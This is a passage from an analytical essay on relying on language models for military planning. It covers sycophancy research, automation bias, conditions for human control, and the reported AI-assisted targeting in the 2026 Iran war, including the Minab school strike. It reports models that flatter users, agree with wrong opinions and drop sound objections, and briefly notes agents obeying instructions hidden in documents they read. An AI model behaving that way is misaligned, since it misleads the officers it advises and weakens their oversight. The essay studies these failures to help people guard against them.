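A model may raise a sound objection to a plan and then drop it when an officer disagrees, or an officer may notice a fault in the model's plan and follow the plan anyway. In both cases the staff believes it has checked the plan when nobody really has.

### What trust should mean

A headquarters needs calibrated reliance, meaning that its officers follow advice when it is likely to be right and reject it when it is likely to be wrong. This demands more than liking a tool, knowing it well or being willing to use it, which people also call trust. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, similarly wants commanders to treat trust as a metric and not as a sentiment. He proposes scoring language models on character, competence and control, much as a commander would assess a junior lieutenant. Such scores could help a headquarters choose a model,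 but they hardly help an officer decide whether a particular piece of advice is right.

Surveys of trust can fail to show who is more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with civilians of similar age and education. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in AI averaged 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the civilians, but the civilians were about twice as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

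If operators come to trust a tool more during a trial like DASH 3, that is not evidence that its plans are accurate. They may trust it more because it is quick and pleasant to use, or because it flatters them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased.

### How models learn to agree

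Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how sycophancy can grow when developers tune a model on people's ratings, the same stage that favours familiar answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the program that learns to predict their ratings will reward agreement. Tuning the model to earn more reward then makes it agree more often.

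Suppose an officer wrongly believes that the invented port can unload 600 tonnes a day. Before tuning, the model would agree with him in 30 per cent of its answers and correct him in the rest. If each agreeing answer earns one point more reward than each correction, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e to the power k, where k is the strength of the tuning. The model then agrees 54 per cent of the time when k is 1 and 76 per cent when k is 2.

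The effect is much smaller on facts the untuned model reliably gets right. If the untuned model would agree only 1 per cent of the time, tuning with k at 2 raises that to about 7 per cent. A model is therefore most likely to defer on subjects where its knowledge is poor, such as the capacity of one particular port. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement. They propose a correction to the reward, but only a developer could apply it.

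What happens inside the model is less clear. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a stated opinion affects the model's processing early and biases which answer it retrieves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work that points to the model overriding what it has learned at a late stage. Whichever is right, an officer can avoid much of the problem by asking for the model's verdict before giving his own.

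### The same plan, a different verdict

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. The models could answer only yes or no. Each decision had two reasonable options, and he asked about both, so a model's own preference cancelled out.

| Wording | Average share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% |
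| Luna is the better choice, right? | 41% |
| Luna is the better choice, maybe? | 68% |
| I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice? | About 72% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% |

Two options can't each be better than the other, so a consistent model would answer yes to "Is it the better choice?" at most half the time. After the statement "I've settled on it", models answered yes well over half the time on average, so they must sometimes have endorsed both options.

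Many newer models resist pressure to agree when a user adds "right?" to a question, but other wording can still sway them. Compared with a neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had "settled on it". Staff who tell a model they have settled on the port and then ask whether it is the better choice are using the riskier wording.

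Half of these decisions were matters of taste and none had a single right answer, so the size of the effect may differ for a military plan. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,600 factual questions with definite answers. The models averaged 57 per cent accuracy without a hint. Accuracy fell to 28 per cent when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong. Claims of expertise or authority made little difference, so a colonel's rank may influence a model less than the word "we", which staffs use all the time.

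Part of that fall may come from the final question, "What do we think?", which a model could reasonably read as a request to repeat the group's opinion. No other wording, including "We think the answer is X. What do you think?", lowered accuracy by more than 16 points. The study tested only publicly downloadable models, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. The larger models resisted wrong opinions better but were no better at recovering from their own errors.

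Sycophancy makes a model's agreement weak evidence that a plan is sound. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites 2025 experiments in which models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average. If a model does that and also agrees with 95 per cent of correct opinions, a staff that is 70 per cent sure of its plan should be only about 78 per cent sure after the model agrees. If the model agreed with just 10 per cent of wrong opinions, the staff should be about 96 per cent sure.

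### Objections made to order

An officer who worries about flattery may order the model to attack the plan. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what such an order does, although it studied research proposals rather than military plans. It gave 12 models 1,099 proposals for machine-learning experiments, without the results, and asked whether each design was sound. The correct answers were based on peer reviewers' scores for the finished papers.

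| | Ordinary request | Told to reject unless clearly strong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 26% | 80% |
| Sound proposals rejected | 8% | 64% |
| Difference | 18 points | 16 points |
| Rejections that are right, if half the proposals are unsound | 76% | 56% |

Under the stricter instruction, the models caught three times as many unsound proposals, but mainly because they rejected far more proposals overall. On average they became slightly worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all proposals, so its verdicts no longer helped distinguish between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, and the gap between its rejection rates for unsound and sound proposals rose from 25 points to 39.

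The comparison is a little unfair because the reviewers had seen results that the models had not. But when experts judged 327 of the proposals without results, the models given the ordinary request still passed 65 per cent of those the experts judged unsound.

The model therefore raises most of its objections because it was asked to. They can still be useful, since even a false alarm can lead a team to recheck its plan. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved teams' predictions of risk under the right conditions. It also notes that colleagues may come to dislike a person in this role, which is less of a problem for software.

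A staff can test whether an objection depends on the plan by submitting the port plan twice, once with a capacity of 500 tonnes a day and once with 600, and telling the model to argue against both versions. If the model criticizes the port equally strongly each time, the officers should ignore how strongly it objects and check only the figures it cites.

Telling a model not to flatter is not a reliable remedy either. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models the same contested questions with hints in opposite directions. An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced the effect of the hints in some models and increased it in others. But having the models consider what they would answer if the user had hinted at the opposite brought the effect close to zero in most of them.

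Some of that improvement may have come from the extra reasoning, because the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with enough room to reason respond to pushback more by correcting real errors than by giving in. One-word tests such as Parikh's may therefore overstate how much a model would flatter a staff that lets it write a full reply.

An instruction can also make a model less definite about correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction reduced shifts to wrong answers by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, two of the three models also turned about a fifth of their correct answers into uncertain ones.

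Training a model to defer less to its users creates the opposite problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained this way accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that giving in to pressure and accepting real evidence partly rely on the same model components, so it is hard to remove the first without weakening the second. Such a model might keep repeating the false warning about low tide after the staff showed it that engineers had deepened the berths.

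### "The machine said it was okay"

People also defer to machines. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame at the Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a course for staff officers. The organisers discouraged one team from using AI at the outset because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan, an AI system, for a solution. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

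Thirty minutes into play, the team realised it didn't have the resources for the plan. One member answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to make the necessary changes and nearly lost the game.

The team's slowness is a sign of anchoring, in which the first proposal people see influences all their later thinking. The member's answer shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. This is a single anecdote, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't compare the team with one that started from a colleague's flawed plan, which might have been just as hard to abandon.

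In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants least familiar with AI changed their answers after AI advice 19 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent at a middle level of familiarity and 22 per cent at the highest. Some of these changes were improvements, so the rates measure reliance, not error. A short introductory course might still make officers rely on AI more before experience makes them careful, but the study did not test this, because it compared different people and trained nobody.

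For the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, they estimate that cadets followed the AI about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians 18 per cent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a far higher range, 60 to 80 per cent, for high-stakes settings. These estimates differ so much that a headquarters would have to measure how often its own staff follow incorrect AI advice.

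Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, a failing they call algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because the total probably includes rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and so had no advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues count 516 cases for the cadets, which is close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions).

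The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of good calibration. It would be a good sign in a headquarters where testing indicated accuracy, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Officers who respond to such labels could also respond to a supplier's unfounded claims.

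### When checking makes the answer worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that predate the current generation of models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat stress that the benefit depends on people actively checking the AI's output.

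A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an AI adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and officers working alone are right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Suppose also that the officers accept 90 per cent of the AI's correct advice. When they reject advice, they work out the problem themselves and may still arrive at the AI's answer.

| Out of 100 pieces of advice | Staff reject half the wrong advice | Staff reject a tenth of it |
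|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that they accept | 72 right | 72 right |
| Correct advice that they reject | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 right | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 right |
| Wrong advice that they reject | 10 × 0.7 = 7 right | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 right |
| Wrong advice that they accept | 0 of 10 right | 0 of 18 right |
| Final answers that are right | 84.6 | 79.0 |
| Advice that they accept | 82 | 90 |

A staff that rejects half of the AI's wrong advice is right more often than either the AI or the staff working alone. A staff that rejects only a tenth of it is right 79 per cent of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the AI. If r is the share of wrong advice the staff rejects, the staff is right 77.6 + 14r per cent of the time, so it matches the AI's 80 per cent when r is about 17 per cent. The staff that rejects only a tenth accepts more advice, and so would seem to trust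 the tool more, but it is right less often than the staff that rejects half.

It is optimistic to assume that the staff does equally well on problems the AI gets wrong, because some problems are hard for both. Suppose the staff is right on only 40 per cent of those problems and 77.5 per cent of the rest, which is still 70 per cent overall. If the team rejects half the wrong advice, it is then right 82.2 per cent of the time and loses more than half its advantage over the AI.

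The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for officers to improve on its advice. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and nothing else changes, they must reject 81 per cent of its wrong advice to be more accurate than the AI alone. They may also reject less of that wrong advice as the AI improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. These percentages count every error equally, but a staff might accept a few more small mistakes in exchange for catching the one that would leave the force without supplies.

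### Losing the skill to check

These calculations also assume that officers working alone will continue to be right 70 per cent of the time. If years of relying on AI lowered that to 60 per cent, the accuracy of the staff that rejects half the wrong advice would fall from 84.6 to 82.8 per cent, and to 60 per cent whenever the software was unavailable.

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports growing concern about such losses. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, warned that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must still be able to critique its output. The article also cites research from the Wharton business school that found users of language models spent less and less time checking results and sometimes relied on answers they knew to be wrong.

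That is evidence of less effort, which may not mean less skill. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to take the AI away and compare its former users with similar officers who had never relied on it. No such trial with military planners seems to exist. Wilcox and Metcalf, who expect routine use of AI to weaken officers' judgement, advise them to stop using it whenever they feel they no longer understand the plan. This is sensible, but officers may not notice when they begin to lose that understanding.

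### Three remedies

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before giving it to an AI. Writing down an answer first should reduce anchoring, and keeping that answer from the model also removes a source of sycophancy. For the port plan, officers could list their own objections and then ask for the model's without telling it which port they prefer.

Forming a view first doesn't prevent automation bias, however. Participants in both aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helped. The team in the July wargame also had time to think without AI, but Wilcox and Metcalf don't mention it writing its own plan, which it could have compared with Donovan's.

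Another remedy is to show officers evidence instead of a confidence score. They can verify "The supply annex requires 600 tonnes a day, and the engineering survey gives a capacity of 500" in a minute, but "The port will be short of capacity, 95 per cent confidence" gives them nothing to check. A high score encourages people to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, while evidence can help them tell which it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as showing that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so a ten-page justification may be no better than a score.

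Trainers can also plant known errors in the AI's advice. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend using training to expose models' weaknesses, although they haven't tested whether this makes planners better at catching errors. The exercise should also include plenty of correct advice, or officers may learn to reject everything. In the calculation above, a staff that caught every error but rejected half the correct advice would be right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for the staff that caught only half the errors.

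Nobody appears to have compared these remedies in a military staff. Checkable evidence looks the most promising, because it helps officers assess the particular piece of advice they have been given. Planted errors are more useful for measuring whether a staff rejects enough wrong advice to do better than the machine. Trainers would have to pool the results of several exercises, because a staff that rejects 2 of 20 planted errors in one exercise could plausibly have a true rejection rate anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent, a range that includes the 17 per cent it needs.

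## What human control of an advisory system requires

With almost every system described so far, a person makes the final decision. An officer can formally approve a plan by signing it unread, but has effective control only if he or she would probably have stopped a bad plan.

Effective control requires time to examine the advice, competence to judge it, access to the evidence behind it, and authority to refuse it without penalty. Plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. A supply expert with a week to spare still can't check the invented port's capacity without the engineering survey. A lieutenant who has the survey and finds the error may keep quiet if she would lose a promotion for speaking up.

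Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough when AI helps identify targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). War on the Rocks cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who documented that a human in the loop provides little protection when a tool's design pushes people to defer to it.

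A force may buy an advisory system because its officers lack competence, and those officers are also the least able to notice when the system is wrong. According to the same article, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps.

### Three deadlines

A staff that reviews a plan over several weeks can send an engineer to measure the berths, so it should have enough time and evidence. It may still lack authority. By the third week the commander may have presented the plan to his superiors, and an officer who then finds that the port is too small would embarrass him by reporting it. A long review can also be split among officers so that one checks the supply annex and another the engineering survey, and both may do their jobs well without noticing that the two documents conflict.

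When an order is due in an hour, an officer can refuse the AI's draft only if there is another order to issue. Suppose the draft arrives 40 minutes before the deadline, checking it takes 25 minutes, and writing a replacement takes 30. The officer can discover that the draft is bad but can't replace it in time. If the staff has already written a short order that needs five minutes of updating, checking the draft and replacing it takes 30 minutes, so the officer can refuse it and still meet the deadline.

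Human control is hardest to maintain when a system makes many recommendations at once. Suppose software recommends 300 changes to the cargo of ships bound for a port, and one officer has six hours to approve them. That leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer can check only 36. If three of the 300 changes would leave essential ammunition behind, a random 36 would include at least one of them only about 32 per cent of the time.

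Nine officers could check the whole list in six hours. A lone officer could instead check only the changes that affect ammunition, fuel and medicine, and approve the rest unchecked. This is often sensible, but the headquarters should then admit that the software is making the remaining decisions, even though an officer signed the list.

### Maven in the Iran war

American forces used AI to produce lists of targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Two weeks later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the role of Maven Smart System at a conference held by its maker, Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action for that unit, including the direction of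 attack and the munitions. An officer could therefore receive both a target and a plan for attacking it from the same program.

The evidence that Anthropic's language model Claude was involved comes from press reports. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The public accounts don't reveal what Claude contributed to any single target.

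American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That is similar to the number of targets proposed, but the public doesn't know how many of the proposed targets were struck or how many proposals the officers rejected. A very low rejection rate would be a reason to doubt that the officers had effective control, unless the proposals were unusually good.

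A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked at the same time and some sites had been in American databases for years. According to Pentagon data that Kane and Chaudhry cite, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports. His claim concerns formal approval. In earlier wars, staffs could need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that each fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this work in minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence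 errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The broadcaster KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

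President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it, without offering evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica pointed out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October, officials were planning to withhold the Pentagon's report at least until after the November elections, although the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way.

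Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* gives one of the fuller summaries.

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Well supported by public evidence | An American Tomahawk hit the school. The site once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show separate walls and entrances by about 2017 and a football field a year later. |
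| Reported by unnamed officials | The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a separate system. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. None of the Pentagon's specialists in limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. |
| Disputed | Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. |
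| Unknown | Whether Claude or any other model proposed or ranked the school, how long anyone spent reviewing it, and whether anyone objected. |

If the officials are right, the staff lacked at least three of the four requirements for effective control. They had little time, they couldn't see the 2019 note, and the people best qualified to recognise a school never looked at the site. The published accounts don't mention anyone trying to refuse, so it is impossible to judge whether the staff had the authority to.

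Other writers reject the idea that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, from March, called the early speculation about AI wrong, but it appeared before Bloomberg's investigation. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, lists earlier mistaken American strikes that did not involve language models, including one on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

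These views are compatible with much of the officials' account. People failed to correct the database, and a staff without Maven could have used the same wrong entry. But relying on software to catch old intelligence, when its maker says it was not meant to do this, may have removed a chance to notice the error. The evidence that AI contributed in this way is much stronger than the evidence that AI chose to attack a school.

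On the separate question of legality, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights. The mission's finding isn't binding, and no court has ruled on it.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This is close to the critique planners want from AI, but the functions could find an analyst's note only if someone had connected Maven to the system that contained it.

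### Operations and strategy

Some people have concluded more broadly from the war that AI helped with operations but was no good at strategy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, bases this on a diplomat's remark that he overheard and paraphrased from memory. The diplomat, whose country is not a main party to the conflict, thought that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience, overestimated the chances of regime change and failed to foresee Iran's countermoves, although it had "presumably" used AI in its strategy.

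Marcus argues that such failures are to be expected because language models lack a robust model of the world, do badly in new situations and flatter their users. These are reasonable concerns, but his argument depends on the word "presumably". If officials never asked a model whether the war would achieve its aims, or if a model warned them and they ignored it, the mistakes were theirs alone.

A commenter on the article describes asking the Chinese model DeepSeek, just before the war, about the chances of replacing the regime with one that Washington could tolerate, and getting the answer that they were basically zero. This anecdote is as weak as the diplomat's remark, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A fair test would need officials' prewar questions to their models and the answers, and the government has published neither. The other half of the claim is also doubtful, since a large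 number of strikes is evidence of speed, and the Minab strike was itself an operational failure.

### What the rules require

Rules written for weapons mostly don't cover planning advice. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A program that recommends a port or only lists targets for people to consider is not a weapon. The law of war still applies to any attack that follows, whoever or whatever suggested it.

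The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, from January 2026, is mainly about speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it requires the department to adopt the most advanced new models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. A presidential memorandum in June repeated this deadline. The memorandum made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but didn't assign the work to any office or direct any money to it.

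Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department can't yet evaluate what it deploys, though they don't oppose rapid adoption and consider the removal of old barriers overdue. They also expect haste to hinder adoption, because operators will avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use its model. Anthropic insisted on keeping restrictions that it has publicly described as covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed officials to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

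Courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August a California court struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so its restrictions remain in force (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing.

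The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The outcome of the case will settle little about control inside a headquarters, because neither of the restrictions Anthropic has described would prevent a staff from trusting an outdated database.

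NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. According to the strategy's summary, it is vital to use technologies such as generative AI as soon as possible where they apply. The strategy also emphasises traceability, reliability and governability, which includes the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Members must work out for themselves how to test a planning tool against these principles. At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies declared that they were "adopting powerful AI models", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*.

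British policy is broader. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for human involvement that suits the context. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. Under both, the people in charge decide how much human involvement a particular use needs.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses can fall under the act for those uses, but the act doesn't set standards for advice on a war plan.

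### Limits, tests and sources

Since the rules leave so much open, a headquarters has to set most of its own conditions. It should start by giving the tool a bounded task, such as comparing every figure in the supply annex with its source. Officers then know what they are relying on the tool for, and they won't be tempted to trust it on another task because it did well on this one. However, they give up help the tool might have provided elsewhere.

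The headquarters should also test the tool on that task before using it. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but the wide range shows why the headquarters should not rely on a model's general reputation instead of testing it.

Good tests take a lot of expert time. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 representative cases, the staff can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. At an hour per case, marking the results would occupy two experts for four working weeks. That would just fit within the Pentagon's 30 days, provided that the headquarters can spare two experts and the tool makes no mistakes. The staff would then have to repeat the whole test for the next model.

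Officers should analyse the problem themselves before they see the AI's answer. This reduces anchoring and gives them something to issue if they reject the advice, as in the example of the order due in an hour. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends that planning exercises include compulsory pauses for reflection, to counter automation bias and strengthen independent judgement. Doing the work twice takes time, so a hurried staff may have to settle for half a page giving its own preferred option and main objections.

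Each claim from the tool should come with its source and the date of the information. The New York Times found that officials targeting the Minab site relied on satellite images about seven years old, according to The Free Press Journal. A date beside the entry would at least have given a reviewer a reason to ask for a new image. It wouldn't have revealed the analyst's note, because a list of sources shows only what the software found. To fix that, somebody has to connect and correct old databases, which is slow work. Maven alone combines more than 150 data inputs.

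### Exercise data and tampered data

On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft, none carrying nuclear weapons, took off in response to a nonexistent attack. A recorded exercise scenario had mistakenly been sent outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Other checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

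AI can spread such mistakes in new ways. A Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost in the process, an officer sees three reports that agree, all derived from one fictional event. No such breach was reported in the American and NATO exercises that the article discusses, both from October 2026.

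Telling a model to treat everything as an exercise isn't enough, because the danger is that other systems will treat its output as real. The output should therefore keep its exercise label through every summary and export. An AI agent in an exercise should have only the permissions it needs there, and those permissions should expire. Before relying on these barriers, organisers can try to break them by removing a label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a real system.

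Such controls can make exercises slower and more artificial. Eurasia Review would address this by keeping the simulated enemy as difficult as possible and restricting only what the results can authorise. Complete separation would go too far, because live exercises need real ships and aircraft.

The enemy can also corrupt the tool's information. War on the Rocks points out that an adversary could feed it decoy formations and false signals without tampering with the software. An AI agent may also follow instructions hidden in a document it reads. The staff should check important claims against a source that the same deception couldn't have reached, such as a patrol's observation if the first report came from intercepted signals.

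The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that these vulnerabilities, though not fundamentally new, have greater consequences once operations depend on AI. The same is true of leaks. A plan copied into an unapproved tool could give the enemy the route, the timing and the staff's own list of weaknesses. Approved tools on closed networks reduce this risk, but they take longer to install and can search fewer outside documents. In May the Pentagon went from allowing one company's models on its most secret networks to allowing models from eight, which gives staffs more choice but also means more suppliers to vet.

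### People who can refuse

If an officer rejects the AI's advice, or the commander overrules an officer who objected to it, somebody should write down the objection and the answer. An incident with no reported AI involvement shows why. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Soldiers told the Associated Press that commanders had ignored warnings about the port's weak defences. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that an Army review concluded the Army had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers, but that some sworn statements in the review conflict with this. Dated notes of the warnings and replies would make the dispute easier to settle.

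Keeping such records takes time and may encourage officers to object to everything to protect themselves. A vindictive commander could also use the records to identify critics. The records therefore help only where officers are not punished for honest objections.

The staff must also be able to plan without the tool. War on the Rocks warns that officers who lose the habit may be helpless when the network fails or the data goes bad. A tool can also be withdrawn. The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end all its Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The deadline falls seven months after Claude's reported use in the opening strikes on Iran. Regular exercises without AI would preserve the skill, but they take up training time, and the headquarters must keep more staff than the software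 might seem to require.

Finally, one named person should make the decision and answer for it. At Minab, some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence, while Palantir says this was never its responsibility. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers. When a check is everyone's job, each person can easily assume somebody else has done it. The headquarters should name the person who approves the plan and the person who confirms that its data is current.

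Naming people as responsible can create bottlenecks and make them overcautious. It can also be unfair, because putting his name on a form doesn't give control to a captain who has 72 seconds per recommendation, and if something goes wrong he will mostly be someone to blame.

### When delay costs lives

The best objection to all these conditions is that delay can kill people too. A surrounded unit needs help immediately, and an enemy with faster software may act before a careful staff finishes checking its sources. If human planning is slow and full of mistakes, insisting on it also has victims, even if they are harder to identify.

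Suppose a surrounded unit is losing two people an hour on average, and an AI has written a route for the column that will relieve it. There is a 5 per cent chance that the route has a fault that would kill 60 people. An hour's check would find half of such faults, and the staff could fix them at once. The check would save 0.05 × 0.5 × 60, or 1.5 lives on average, but the unit would lose two people during the delay. A ten-minute check that finds 40 per cent of the faults would save 1.2 lives on average, and the unit would lose about 0.3. The staff should therefore do the short check rather than the long one or none.

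If the column can turn back during the first hour, the staff can send it after ten minutes of checking and keep checking while it drives. How strict the conditions should be therefore depends on how easily the staff can reverse the decision and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Advice | If it turns out to be wrong | Reasonable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unload the ships in a different order | The staff changes the order back and loses an hour or two. | A bounded task, prior testing, a named officer and occasional spot checks. |
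| Relieve a surrounded unit by a new route | Many people could die, but the column can turn back early on. | A short check of the main facts before departure and a fuller one on the way. |
| Make the fishing harbour the main port, in three months' time | The force could run out of supplies after ships have sailed. | All of the conditions, since there is time for them. |
| Strike a building | Nobody can undo it. | All of the conditions, and a second person who examines the original intelligence. |

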